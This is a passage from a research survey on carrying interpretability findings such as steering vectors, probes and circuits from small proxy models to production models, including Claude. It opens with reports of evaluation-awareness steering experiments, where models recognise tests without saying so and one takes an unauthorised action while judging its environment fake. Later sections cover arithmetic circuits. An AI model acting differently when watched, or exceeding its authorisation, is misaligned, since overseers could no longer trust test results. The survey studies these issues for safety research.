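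Hua also suggests that the steering may have been too limited. Anthropic steered at only one layer, and the model still mentioned tests some of the time. Hua would have liked to see several layers steered together until the mentions stopped. A commenter replied that this might not help, because steering could stop the mentions by making the model less inclined to say controversial things, while leaving it just as aware of the test. Neither had data to settle the question, but Hua answered that stated and unstated awareness probably decrease together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests.

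The most informative follow-up would run both models on the same scenarios and prompts, and plot the effect of steering against its strength for both chosen and random vectors. If the chosen vectors made Opus 4.5 misbehave no more than the random ones did, even at strengths that eliminated its remarks about tests, the training-based explanation would look much more plausible.

### What came from outside, and what came from the target

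Anthropic computed all the steering vectors in these experiments from Claude's own activations, rather than taking them from a smaller or open model. The general method of contrasting prompts did come from outside, as did the wording of some prompts for Opus 4.5, which the researchers borrowed from work on open models.

The experiments can therefore confirm that an idea and a recipe carry over to the target, but not that a proxy and the target represent evaluation awareness in the same way. The recipe finds whatever direction separates the two prompts in each model, and it will nearly always find one because two different prompts nearly always produce different activations. The layer and the strength were also specific to the target, and the researchers had to find a workable strength by experiment.

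### Later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to test the successors of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The effects were again small for Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February (Anthropic, 2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main finding that inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern for that model, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

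This pattern may mean that the models would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the models recognise suspicious requests, in which case they would do it with real requests too. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to inhibit the same vectors while a model responds to real misuse attempts from its deployment records. If it cooperated more there too, the vectors would also be helping to prevent misuse outside tests.

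In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses contrast vectors only as probes, including the pair about testing and conversation from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. It warns that such probes may pick up spurious concepts, which would also be a problem when steering with the same vectors. The card reports that the model said it was being evaluated in about 6% of simulated conversations, and describes the effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour as modest so far.

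How often a model mentions that it might be in a test has also become a poor guide to whether it can recognise one. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always stated. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the institute's main scenarios, but it was right 95% of the time when asked to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies. A steering experiment that measures success by a fall in these mentions could leave most of the model's ability to recognise tests unchanged.

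The newest evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, an auxiliary system that turns an activation into a short description in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports applying it mostly to transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise a test, didn't say so, and behaved well, and others in which it seemed to regard its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Like a probe, and unlike steering, this method doesn't show what caused the behaviour, and because of how the transcripts were selected, the results can't be used to estimate how often either case occurs. But they suggest that recognising a test can accompany bad behaviour as well as good, which may be one reason why inhibiting that recognition has inconsistent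 effects.

### Steering methods tried on 36 models

Anthropic's experiments test one method on a single family of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests three published methods that earlier researchers had demonstrated on a few models each. It uses up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three methods builds its vector from contrasting prompts, so the results are more relevant to steering in general than to the Claude experiments.

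The first method, DoLa, aims to make models more truthful. It compares the predictions at the final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. Its inventors reported results only for the original Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models with a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Even with the best settings for each model, accuracy rose in only two, Llama 7B (from 26% to 32%) and Pythia 6.9B (from 23% to 26%). It stayed the same in five and fell in three, including Qwen 2 72B (from 44% to 39%).

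The failures seem to come from DoLa's assumption that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing them with earlier layers revealed little about which answer was right.

The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt later compared with induction heads. The researcher adds this vector to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no examples. A task vector, which is simpler, is the whole residual stream at one layer and token of a prompt with examples. The researcher uses it to overwrite the corresponding activation in a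 prompt without them.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital and translating between languages. For each model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the steered model exceeded each share of the five-example accuracy.

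| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

With the original settings, function vectors failed to get past the halfway mark in 53% of pairings. A search over strengths and numbers of heads cut that to 24%, and task vectors failed in 31%. These are percentages of model-task pairings, not of models, and the same model could do well on capitals and badly on translation. The figures for the best settings are optimistic because they use the highest score from many attempts.

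The improvement from searching over settings shows how easily fixed settings can give a false negative. In 29% of pairings, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy with the original settings but succeeded with others. Some models needed the vector added at a much greater strength than in the original study. Others needed vectors built from many more heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. That result also undermines the method's underlying claim that a handful of heads carries the task information.

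Size does not explain the failures. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors. Training a model to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no design feature, such as the number of layers or the type of attention, that predicted which models would respond. They could not separate the effects of training data, which also differed from model to model.

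If a steering method fails in a new target at the proxy's layer and strength, that failure isn't evidence against the finding. Researchers have to search for settings in the target, and a wide enough search will sometimes find an effect by luck. To guard against this, they can choose the settings on one set of scenarios, test them on another, and run the same search on the random directions.

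## Can a finding be translated into the target instead of rediscovered?

Researchers can translate the proxy's vector into the target using a map fitted between the two models' activations, whereas Anthropic computed a new vector for Claude. If the translated vector works, that suggests the two models represent the concept in related ways, which a vector computed in the target can't show.

The vector needs translating because each model has its own coordinates. Gemma-2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2 9B with 3,584, so a vector from one has the wrong number of entries for the other. Two models of equal width would still need a translation, since nothing in training makes the hundredth number mean the same thing in both.

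### Fitting the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and save the activations at one layer of each. Researchers often choose layers at the same relative depth, which was the strongest baseline in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026).
2. Fit an affine map, which multiplies the proxy's activation by a matrix and adds a fixed offset, to predict the target's activation at the same token.
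3. Multiply the proxy's direction by the matrix and rescale the result.
4. Steer the target with it, alongside controls.

In symbols, with *x<sub>j</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>* for the proxy's and target's activations at token *j*, and *v* for the proxy's direction:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum_j \lVert A x_j + b - y_j \rVert^2, \qquad \hat v = \frac{A v}{\lVert A v \rVert}$$

Suppose both models have two-dimensional activations. Three texts give (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the proxy, and (3, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 1) in the target. A unit step along the proxy's first axis corresponds to (0, 2) in the target, a unit step along its second axis corresponds to (−1, 0), and the offset is (3, 1). If the proxy's direction for politeness is (2, 3), the translated direction is 2 × (0, 2) + 3 × (−1, 0) = (−3, 4), or (−0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1.

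Step 3 leaves out the offset because a direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels. Adding it would turn (−3, 4) into (0, 5), and would push every translated direction towards (3, 1), whatever that direction represents.

To reuse a probe, researchers fit a map from the target's activations to the proxy's, then apply the proxy's probe to the translated activations.

### Within one model family

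Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, predict that an affine map should exist between any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They tested this by moving steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. Their vector for refusal came from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, while the map came from general text, with some chat logs added for one version. The translated vector changed the larger model's responses to harmful requests much as its native vector did, although they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the effects of the two vectors were also highly correlated. (Their formula for translating a vector includes the offset, which may have blurred the results slightly.)

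They also fitted a linear map between the two models' SAE dictionaries, which have 16,384 directions each, but this evidence is much weaker. The map left a total error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squared errors), far less than for the random matrices they tried. But they paired the dictionary entries by number, and nothing makes two separately trained SAEs list their features in the same order. If each entry has length 1, as is usual, the total error would be 128 with no map, and a map with 3,584 inputs would reduce it to about 113 even for unrelated dictionaries.

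*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured how much the map itself loses. Model stitching starts a computation in one model, passes it through the map halfway, and finishes it in the other model. Starting in Gemma-2 2B and finishing in the 9B model gave a prediction error of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. In all three of the paper's model pairs, stitching from the smaller model into the larger one did no better than the smaller model alone.

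The output of a map from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B can vary in at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. Translation therefore can't find anything the larger model represents only in the remaining dimensions, including concepts the smaller model never learned.

A translated SAE performs poorly without further training, but it is a useful starting point for training a new one. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, starting from the translated SAE cut the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%, even after counting the compute used to fit the map. The paper's headline figure of 50% is the top of that range, and it assumes that someone has already trained the smaller SAE and saved the activations. For the smallest SAEs, fitting the map took more compute than it saved.

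Chen and colleagues also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. A probe trained on the 70M model was about as accurate on activations translated from the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model. On the Gemma pair, they tested steering vectors that make a model reply in another language. For some languages the translated vector worked about as well as one made in the target model, and for others it had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

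They found a similar split among SAE features in GPT-2 small and medium. To sort the features, they had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "The nurse packed gauze, tape, and scissors" might become "My uncle sold lamps, rugs, and clocks". A structural feature, such as one for the last comma in a list, fires on both sentences, while a feature for meaning, such as one for medical supplies, fires only on the first. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

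This comparison uses a correlation, so it doesn't show what the features do in the larger model. One feature that turns down an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium, but there it also turned up another head's attention, an effect Chen and colleagues couldn't explain.

Most findings that people want to apply to a large model, such as those about evaluation awareness, concern meaning rather than sentence structure. A high average transfer rate is weak evidence that any particular one will transfer.

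### Between model families

Models from different companies usually split text into different tokens, so researchers can't pair the models' activations token by token. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead took each feature's highest activation anywhere in a passage and paired these values passage by passage. They used Gemma-2 2B's labelled SAE features as a reference dictionary and mapped them into Llama-3.1 8B and other models.

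For ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, they compared translated steering vectors with native ones at five layers of Llama. The score is the increase in the share of outputs that express the concept, as a percentage of the largest increase possible. Native vectors averaged 37.8, translated vectors 32.2 and random directions 2.5.

That average combines layers with very different results. At layer 19, where native steering worked best, native vectors scored 51.1 and translated vectors scored 36.7. At layer 3, the translated vectors did slightly better, but both kinds were weak there. Someone who wanted the strongest available effect would therefore lose more by translating than the average suggests.

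The type of map mattered more than the choice between native and translated vectors. The scores above come from orthogonal Procrustes, a map that can rotate the activations but not stretch them. Ordinary linear regression on the same texts averaged 4.6, barely better than random directions. In a separate test of matching features across the two models, regression did well with 10,000 training passages but failed almost completely with 500,000. A failed translation may therefore reflect a poor map rather than a difference between the models.

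In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues applied learned maps to two safety problems: refusing harmful requests and removing backdoors, so that a hidden trigger in the prompt no longer sets off unwanted behaviour. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, vectors from one model changed the behaviour of another in the predicted way. They also built a harder test in which useful knowledge is tied to the backdoor, so a successful intervention must separate the two.

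Bello and colleagues point out that this work mainly used nonlinear maps and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones. It also fitted each map on the same data used to produce the steering vectors, which makes success harder to interpret.

### From 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion

*VERS* (Vitenko, November 2026) spans the largest size gap so far between source and target models. It found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its work less often, and moved that direction to three larger Qwen3 models. The largest has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

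Vitenko made the direction with a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words and can rebuild the activation from that description. Vitenko used 35 points in one maths solution where the 1.7B model was about to write something like "Wait" and start a check. Vitenko edited the description at each point so that it predicted an ordinary next step, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences across the 35 points. For each larger model, Vitenko used texts that both models had processed to fit an affine map from the small model's activations to the larger model's, then added the translated direction at paragraph breaks while the larger model reasoned.

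| Model | Tokens saved | Accuracy change | Accuracy change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The first two columns of results come from 400 questions that the larger models nearly always answer correctly, so harm is hard to detect there. The results on the competition problems show clear harm.

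The savings are also more alike than they would be without tuning, because for each larger model Vitenko chose the steering strength that brought its saving on practice questions closest to the 1.7B model's. The results therefore show that the direction works in each model at some strength, but not that the same strength has the same effect at every size.

Random directions sent through the same maps made the outputs longer, so neither the maps nor general disturbance explains the shortening. In the 8B model, the translated direction shortened outputs more than a native one, which shortened them by 26.7%, but the two directions were made by different methods. Vitenko made the native one by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the average before ordinary ones. A direction made the same way in the 1.7B model and then translated shortened outputs by 22.0%, so with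 the method held constant, translation lost a little under a fifth of the effect.

The tool for reading activations carried over only partly. On web and chat text, activations rebuilt from the tool's descriptions explained 0.632 of the variance in the 1.7B model, 0.334 in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 30B model. Vitenko didn't test the 235B model. Most of the loss came from putting the activations into words. Without that step, the maps kept 0.584 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.686 in the 30B model.

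The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. Vitenko looked at paragraph breaks where the 1.7B model and a larger one had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. Differences between the descriptions correlated only weakly with this gap (0.07 to 0.19). A translated reading tool might therefore describe a prompt well but miss how the target is about to respond to it.

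### Translating a circuit

A circuit consists of components rather than a direction, so it needs a different kind of map. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, from April 2026, starts with an importance score for each attention head and MLP layer in the proxy. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components and Llama-3 3B has 700. A matrix *W* turns the proxy's scores *s* into predicted scores for the target, and a sigmoid function turns each prediction into a number between 0 and 1:

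$$\hat s = sW, \qquad m_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat s_j}}$$

These numbers form a soft mask. The target processes a corrupted prompt, and each component's output becomes a mixture of its values from the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\tilde a_j = m_j\, a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\, a_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

A component with a predicted score of 2 gets a mask value of 0.88, so its output is 88% clean. Training adjusts *W* to make the following loss as small as possible:

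$$\text{loss} = D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P_{\text{clean}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{mixed}}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j$$

The first term measures how far the mixed run's predictions are from the clean run's. The second is the average mask value over the target's *n* components, and *λ* sets its weight. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be to keep every component clean. Because the mask is continuous, the researchers can train it with ordinary gradient-based methods, without knowing the target's circuit in advance.

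The most demanding test fitted *W* on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. The table shows the results of translating from Llama-3 1B to 3B, with faithfulness averaged over circuits of many sizes. An untrained random map scores 0.25 on every task. "Direct" means importance scores estimated in the target itself.

| Task | Direct | Translated | Proxy scores scrambled | Map shuffled |
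|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The translated circuits scored 0.44 on average and the direct ones 0.38. But the whole advantage comes from arithmetic, where the direct method did hardly better than a random map. On the other four tasks, the direct method averaged 0.44 and translation 0.41. A score of 0.41 is still good for a map built without data from the task it was tested on.

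To test whether the proxy's circuit matters, the researchers gave the trained map the proxy's scores in the wrong order (the scrambled column). On most tasks this removed most of the gain over a random map. On easy science questions the score was still 0.40, so most of the gain there came from what the map had learned in training rather than from knowing which proxy components were important. A fixed map that matched layers by relative depth scored 0.25 throughout.

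The results were weaker for other pairs of models. The next table gives the best translated score on the multiple-choice task from several training set-ups. The last column shows the share of the gap between a random map and the direct method that translation closed.

| Models | Translated | Direct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
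| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The paper instead divides the translated score by the direct one, which gives 28% to 33% for the Qwen pairs. A random map would score 22% to 25% on that measure, so almost nothing transferred in Qwen. For Llama, the translated score was about the same with a 3B or an 8B target, while the direct score more than doubled from 3B to 8B. The result for the 3B model is therefore near-perfect in large part because the direct method scored low. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the translated circuit for the name task scored 0.25, the same as a random map, while the direct method scored 1.42.

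### Did the map supply the finding?

Researchers fit all of these maps using the target's own activations or outputs. A sceptic can therefore argue that the fitting itself produced the finding in the target, and that a successful translation is no evidence of what the two models share.

In one situation this is almost certainly right. Suppose a researcher makes the proxy's vector by subtracting the average activation for casual texts from the average for formal ones, and fits the map on the same texts. Write the two averages as *x̄*<sub>+</sub> and *x̄*<sub>−</sub> in the proxy, and *ȳ*<sub>+</sub> and *ȳ*<sub>−</sub> in the target. If the map fits these averages well, then

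$$A(\bar x_+ - \bar x_-) = (A\bar x_+ + b) - (A\bar x_- + b) \approx \bar y_+ - \bar y_-$$

The right-hand side is the target's native vector. The translated vector matches it because of how the researcher fitted the map, and would match it even if the models had nothing else in common.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a small experiment that may have run into this problem. The experiment fitted a map from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama-8B on some of the study's own test materials, then used the map to translate Qwen's direction for what a user intends. The translated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with Llama's native one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Steering with it raised Llama's score on new items from 0.56 to 1.00, but a random direction of the same length also raised the score to 0.69. On new texts, the map predicted Llama's activations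 worse than a constant guess. The paper labels the experiment exploratory and treats the match between the directions as the real evidence. But if the map's training texts contained the same contrast, the formula above would explain much of that match.

Fitting the map on unrelated text largely answers this version of the objection, because the map must then work on a contrast it wasn't fitted to. Bello and colleagues and Vitenko used general text. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps only on harmless requests and used them to move a direction for unsafe tool use in three model families, with targets of up to 70 billion parameters. The translated directions changed behaviour in all three targets, but were not consistently stronger or weaker than native ones. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (May 2026) likewise rebuilds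 a direction in a new model without any examples of the behaviour from that model.

A direction computed from shuffled labels is a stricter control than a direction made of random numbers, because it is still a combination of real activations. The random SAE features in the Claude experiments are a similar control. In the experiments by Bonás and colleagues, random directions changed the larger models' behaviour by less than 2 percentage points, but in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a shuffled-label direction had a larger effect in one test than the translated direction did.

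*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a pass rule for such controls. It compares each direction with a random one, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source, all of the same length. The direction passes only if every control has less than half its effect. A useful additional control would be to send a proxy direction for an unrelated concept through the same map, to test whether the map turns any meaningful direction into an effective one.

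Another check is to fit the map on mismatched texts, pairing the proxy's activation for one passage with the target's activation for another. This map is fitted using the target's activations but has no information about how the two models correspond. If directions still "transfer" through it, the effect comes from the target alone.

More flexible maps need these checks more, because they can fit their training tasks better while being worse at capturing a correspondence that holds for other tasks. In the circuit experiments, replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.50 when the map was trained and tested on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks left out of training.

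Comparing translated directions only with native ones can also mislead, because both may have little effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal, separate from the one on sign errors, that moved directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time and native ones 68.0%, but the baseline was 65.7%. With only five models, the advantage of translation was not statistically significant.

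A successful translation is evidence that the two models' directions correspond across many texts, and the steering test shows that the translated direction affects the target's behaviour. Even if the translation passes every control, these results don't show that the models share a mechanism. Both models process the same texts, and both may end up with a direction for "this is French" after computing it in different ways. Researchers would still need patching to find out whether the two models compute or use the information in the same way.

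### When a native vector is cheaper

Translating a single steering vector usually takes more compute than making it directly in the target. Bello and colleagues made their refusal vector from 256 requests, or about 10,000 tokens to run through the target if a request averages 40 tokens. For their base models, fitting the map took ten million tokens, run through both models. The researcher has already written the contrasting prompts for the proxy, so making the vector in the target takes almost no extra work.

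Translation doesn't avoid the need for access to the target either. The map requires the target's activations, and the researcher still has to find a steering strength that works there. Anyone with that access can also compute a steering vector directly in the target.

The same is true of a single circuit. To predict circuits for new tasks, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* trained its map on roughly 31,000 to 65,000 examples from other tasks, with clean and corrupted runs in the target. According to the paper, the saving comes only when researchers reuse the map for many tasks.

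A map is more worthwhile when the finding would take a lot of work to reproduce in the target. Training and labelling an SAE takes far more work than writing a few hundred prompts, and a single map can carry thousands of the SAE's features at once. Translation can also help when the target almost never shows the behaviour in question. Bonás and colleagues note that well-behaved models may produce too few unsafe responses to compute a stable direction, whereas a model that produces them more often can supply the examples.

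Researchers may also translate a vector to find out whether two models represent a concept in the same way. They then also need the native vector to compare it with, so translation adds to the work of the test.

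## Which findings have been followed from a small model to a production model?

Researchers have followed two findings from small or open models into a production model. One is about how models add numbers, and the other is about how they distinguish names they know from names they don't. In both cases, the production model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers found parts of each finding in Haiku, but their work was exploratory and was not designed to test the earlier claims.

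### Planned tests and independent rediscoveries

A later study can support an earlier finding in two ways. In a planned test, researchers derive a prediction from the finding and check it in another model. In an independent rediscovery, researchers studying another model for other reasons find the same mechanism.

Researchers running a planned test know what to look for, and if they can choose among many layers and settings, they may find a match even when the mechanism isn't there. Rediscoveries in open-ended studies are less prone to this problem. But if an open-ended study doesn't find the mechanism, that is only weak evidence that the mechanism is absent, because the researchers may have been looking elsewhere.

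Suppose, for illustration, that a flexible planned test finds a match 95% of the time if the target has the mechanism and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A match then multiplies the odds that the target has the mechanism by only 1.6 (0.95/0.60), while a failure divides them by 8 (0.40/0.05). Now suppose an open-ended study would report the mechanism 20% of the time if it is there and 2% of the time if it isn't. Finding it multiplies the odds by 10, but not finding it lowers them by only 18%. Fixing a pass mark in advance would make a match in the planned test stronger evidence, because it would lower the 60% false-match rate.

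Independence is a matter of degree. The researchers in the later study have often read the earlier one, and may use similar tools.

### Adding on a clock

The arithmetic case begins with a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained only on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The answer in this task is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 80 + 59 gives 26. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the rest right.

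From the weights, the researchers worked out what it had learned. The model places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next is *k*/113 of a full turn. If the two numbers sit at angles *θ* and *φ*, the model adds the angles with a standard identity:

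$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

For the sum of *a* and *b*, the logit for each possible answer *c* is then roughly a weighted sum over the circles:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add 36 and 59 at frequency 14, it places 36 at 52/113 of the way round a circle and 59 at 35/113. The total is 87/113, which is the position of 95, so 95 gets a cosine of 1. One circle isn't enough, because 103 is only 1/113 of a turn away and gets 0.998. But at frequency 35, 103 is almost opposite 95 and gets −0.99. Adding the cosines from all five circles gives 95 the highest logit.

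Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. The results were broadly similar for other depths and other primes. Few mechanisms have such complete evidence. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other researchers got small networks to learn different circuits for the same task just by changing the training settings.

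### From a clock to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based their hypothesis about how general-purpose language models add on this algorithm. Their study was therefore a planned test, though a loose one, because they chose the circles after looking at one model's activations. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

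These models do ordinary addition, which doesn't start again at 113, and they use different circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line that tracks size. A circle stretched along this line makes a helix. The table shows 36 + 59 on each circle, with positions given as remainders.

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this implies about the answer |
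|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or very close |

On the largest circle, 94 and 96 are less than 4 degrees from 95, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. On the smallest circle, they are on the opposite side from 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by running a model on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the value that a fitted nine-term helix gives for the right one. In GPT-J, at the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation for the right number. Nine principal components, the best general-purpose summary of that size, raised the logit by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to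 the numbers in scrambled order had no relevant effect.

The researchers traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers couldn't isolate how the MLPs produce the third helix from the first two, the step that would have to use the identity above. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama, although Llama was the best at addition, with 98% of answers right against 81% for GPT-J and 77% for Pythia. They suspect the helix mattered less because Llama uses a different type of MLP. The circles had therefore carried over from the toy model, but the full algorithm was still a hypothesis.

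### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then studied a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a replacement model, which has 30 million easier-to-interpret features in place of the neurons in Haiku's MLPs, to trace which features contributed to an answer. They checked the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

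For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in the model. In one, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92, which gives an estimate of the answer. In the other, a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5, which gives the last digit. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough because it only has to be less than 5 away from the right answer.

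When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. They found none of these steps in the features they had traced.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes, because the swap had to produce one particular wrong digit, the 8 from 9 + 9.

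The Haiku study came out in March 2025, a month after the helix paper, and started from features rather than a hypothesis about circles. It is close to an independent rediscovery of periodic number features. The last-digit path has the same function as the circle that repeats every 10, and the size path has roughly the same function as the straight line and the largest circle. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work from 2024 that found a similar split, with MLP layers approximating the size of the answer and attention layers handling the remainders.

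Lindsey and colleagues interpret Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 as an entry in a memorised addition table, so their results don't confirm that the model adds by rotation. Both descriptions could be true of the same computation, because a tool that divides a computation into separate features might show a smooth rotation as a list of cases. Patching fitted helices into Haiku, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did in GPT-J, would help settle this.

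### Why periodic features turn up everywhere

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in much simpler word embeddings. The same patterns appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. A new language model is almost certain to have periodic number features, so finding them is weak evidence that it adds on a clock.

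A periodic pattern in a model's number embeddings may not be usable. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern with period 10, but a probe on its number embeddings did no better than chance at finding the last digit. The same kind of probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda and colleagues, among others, for inferring modular structure from such patterns. The criticism applies to only part of the evidence for modular structure in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model, which also includes the model's weights and the effects of removing frequencies. Probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect across models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so usable versions of these features persist across that range of sizes.

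*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the clock account where it might fail, by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Months repeat every 12, and earlier work had found that models represent them in a circle, so the toy model suggests that Llama would add on a clock with 12 positions.

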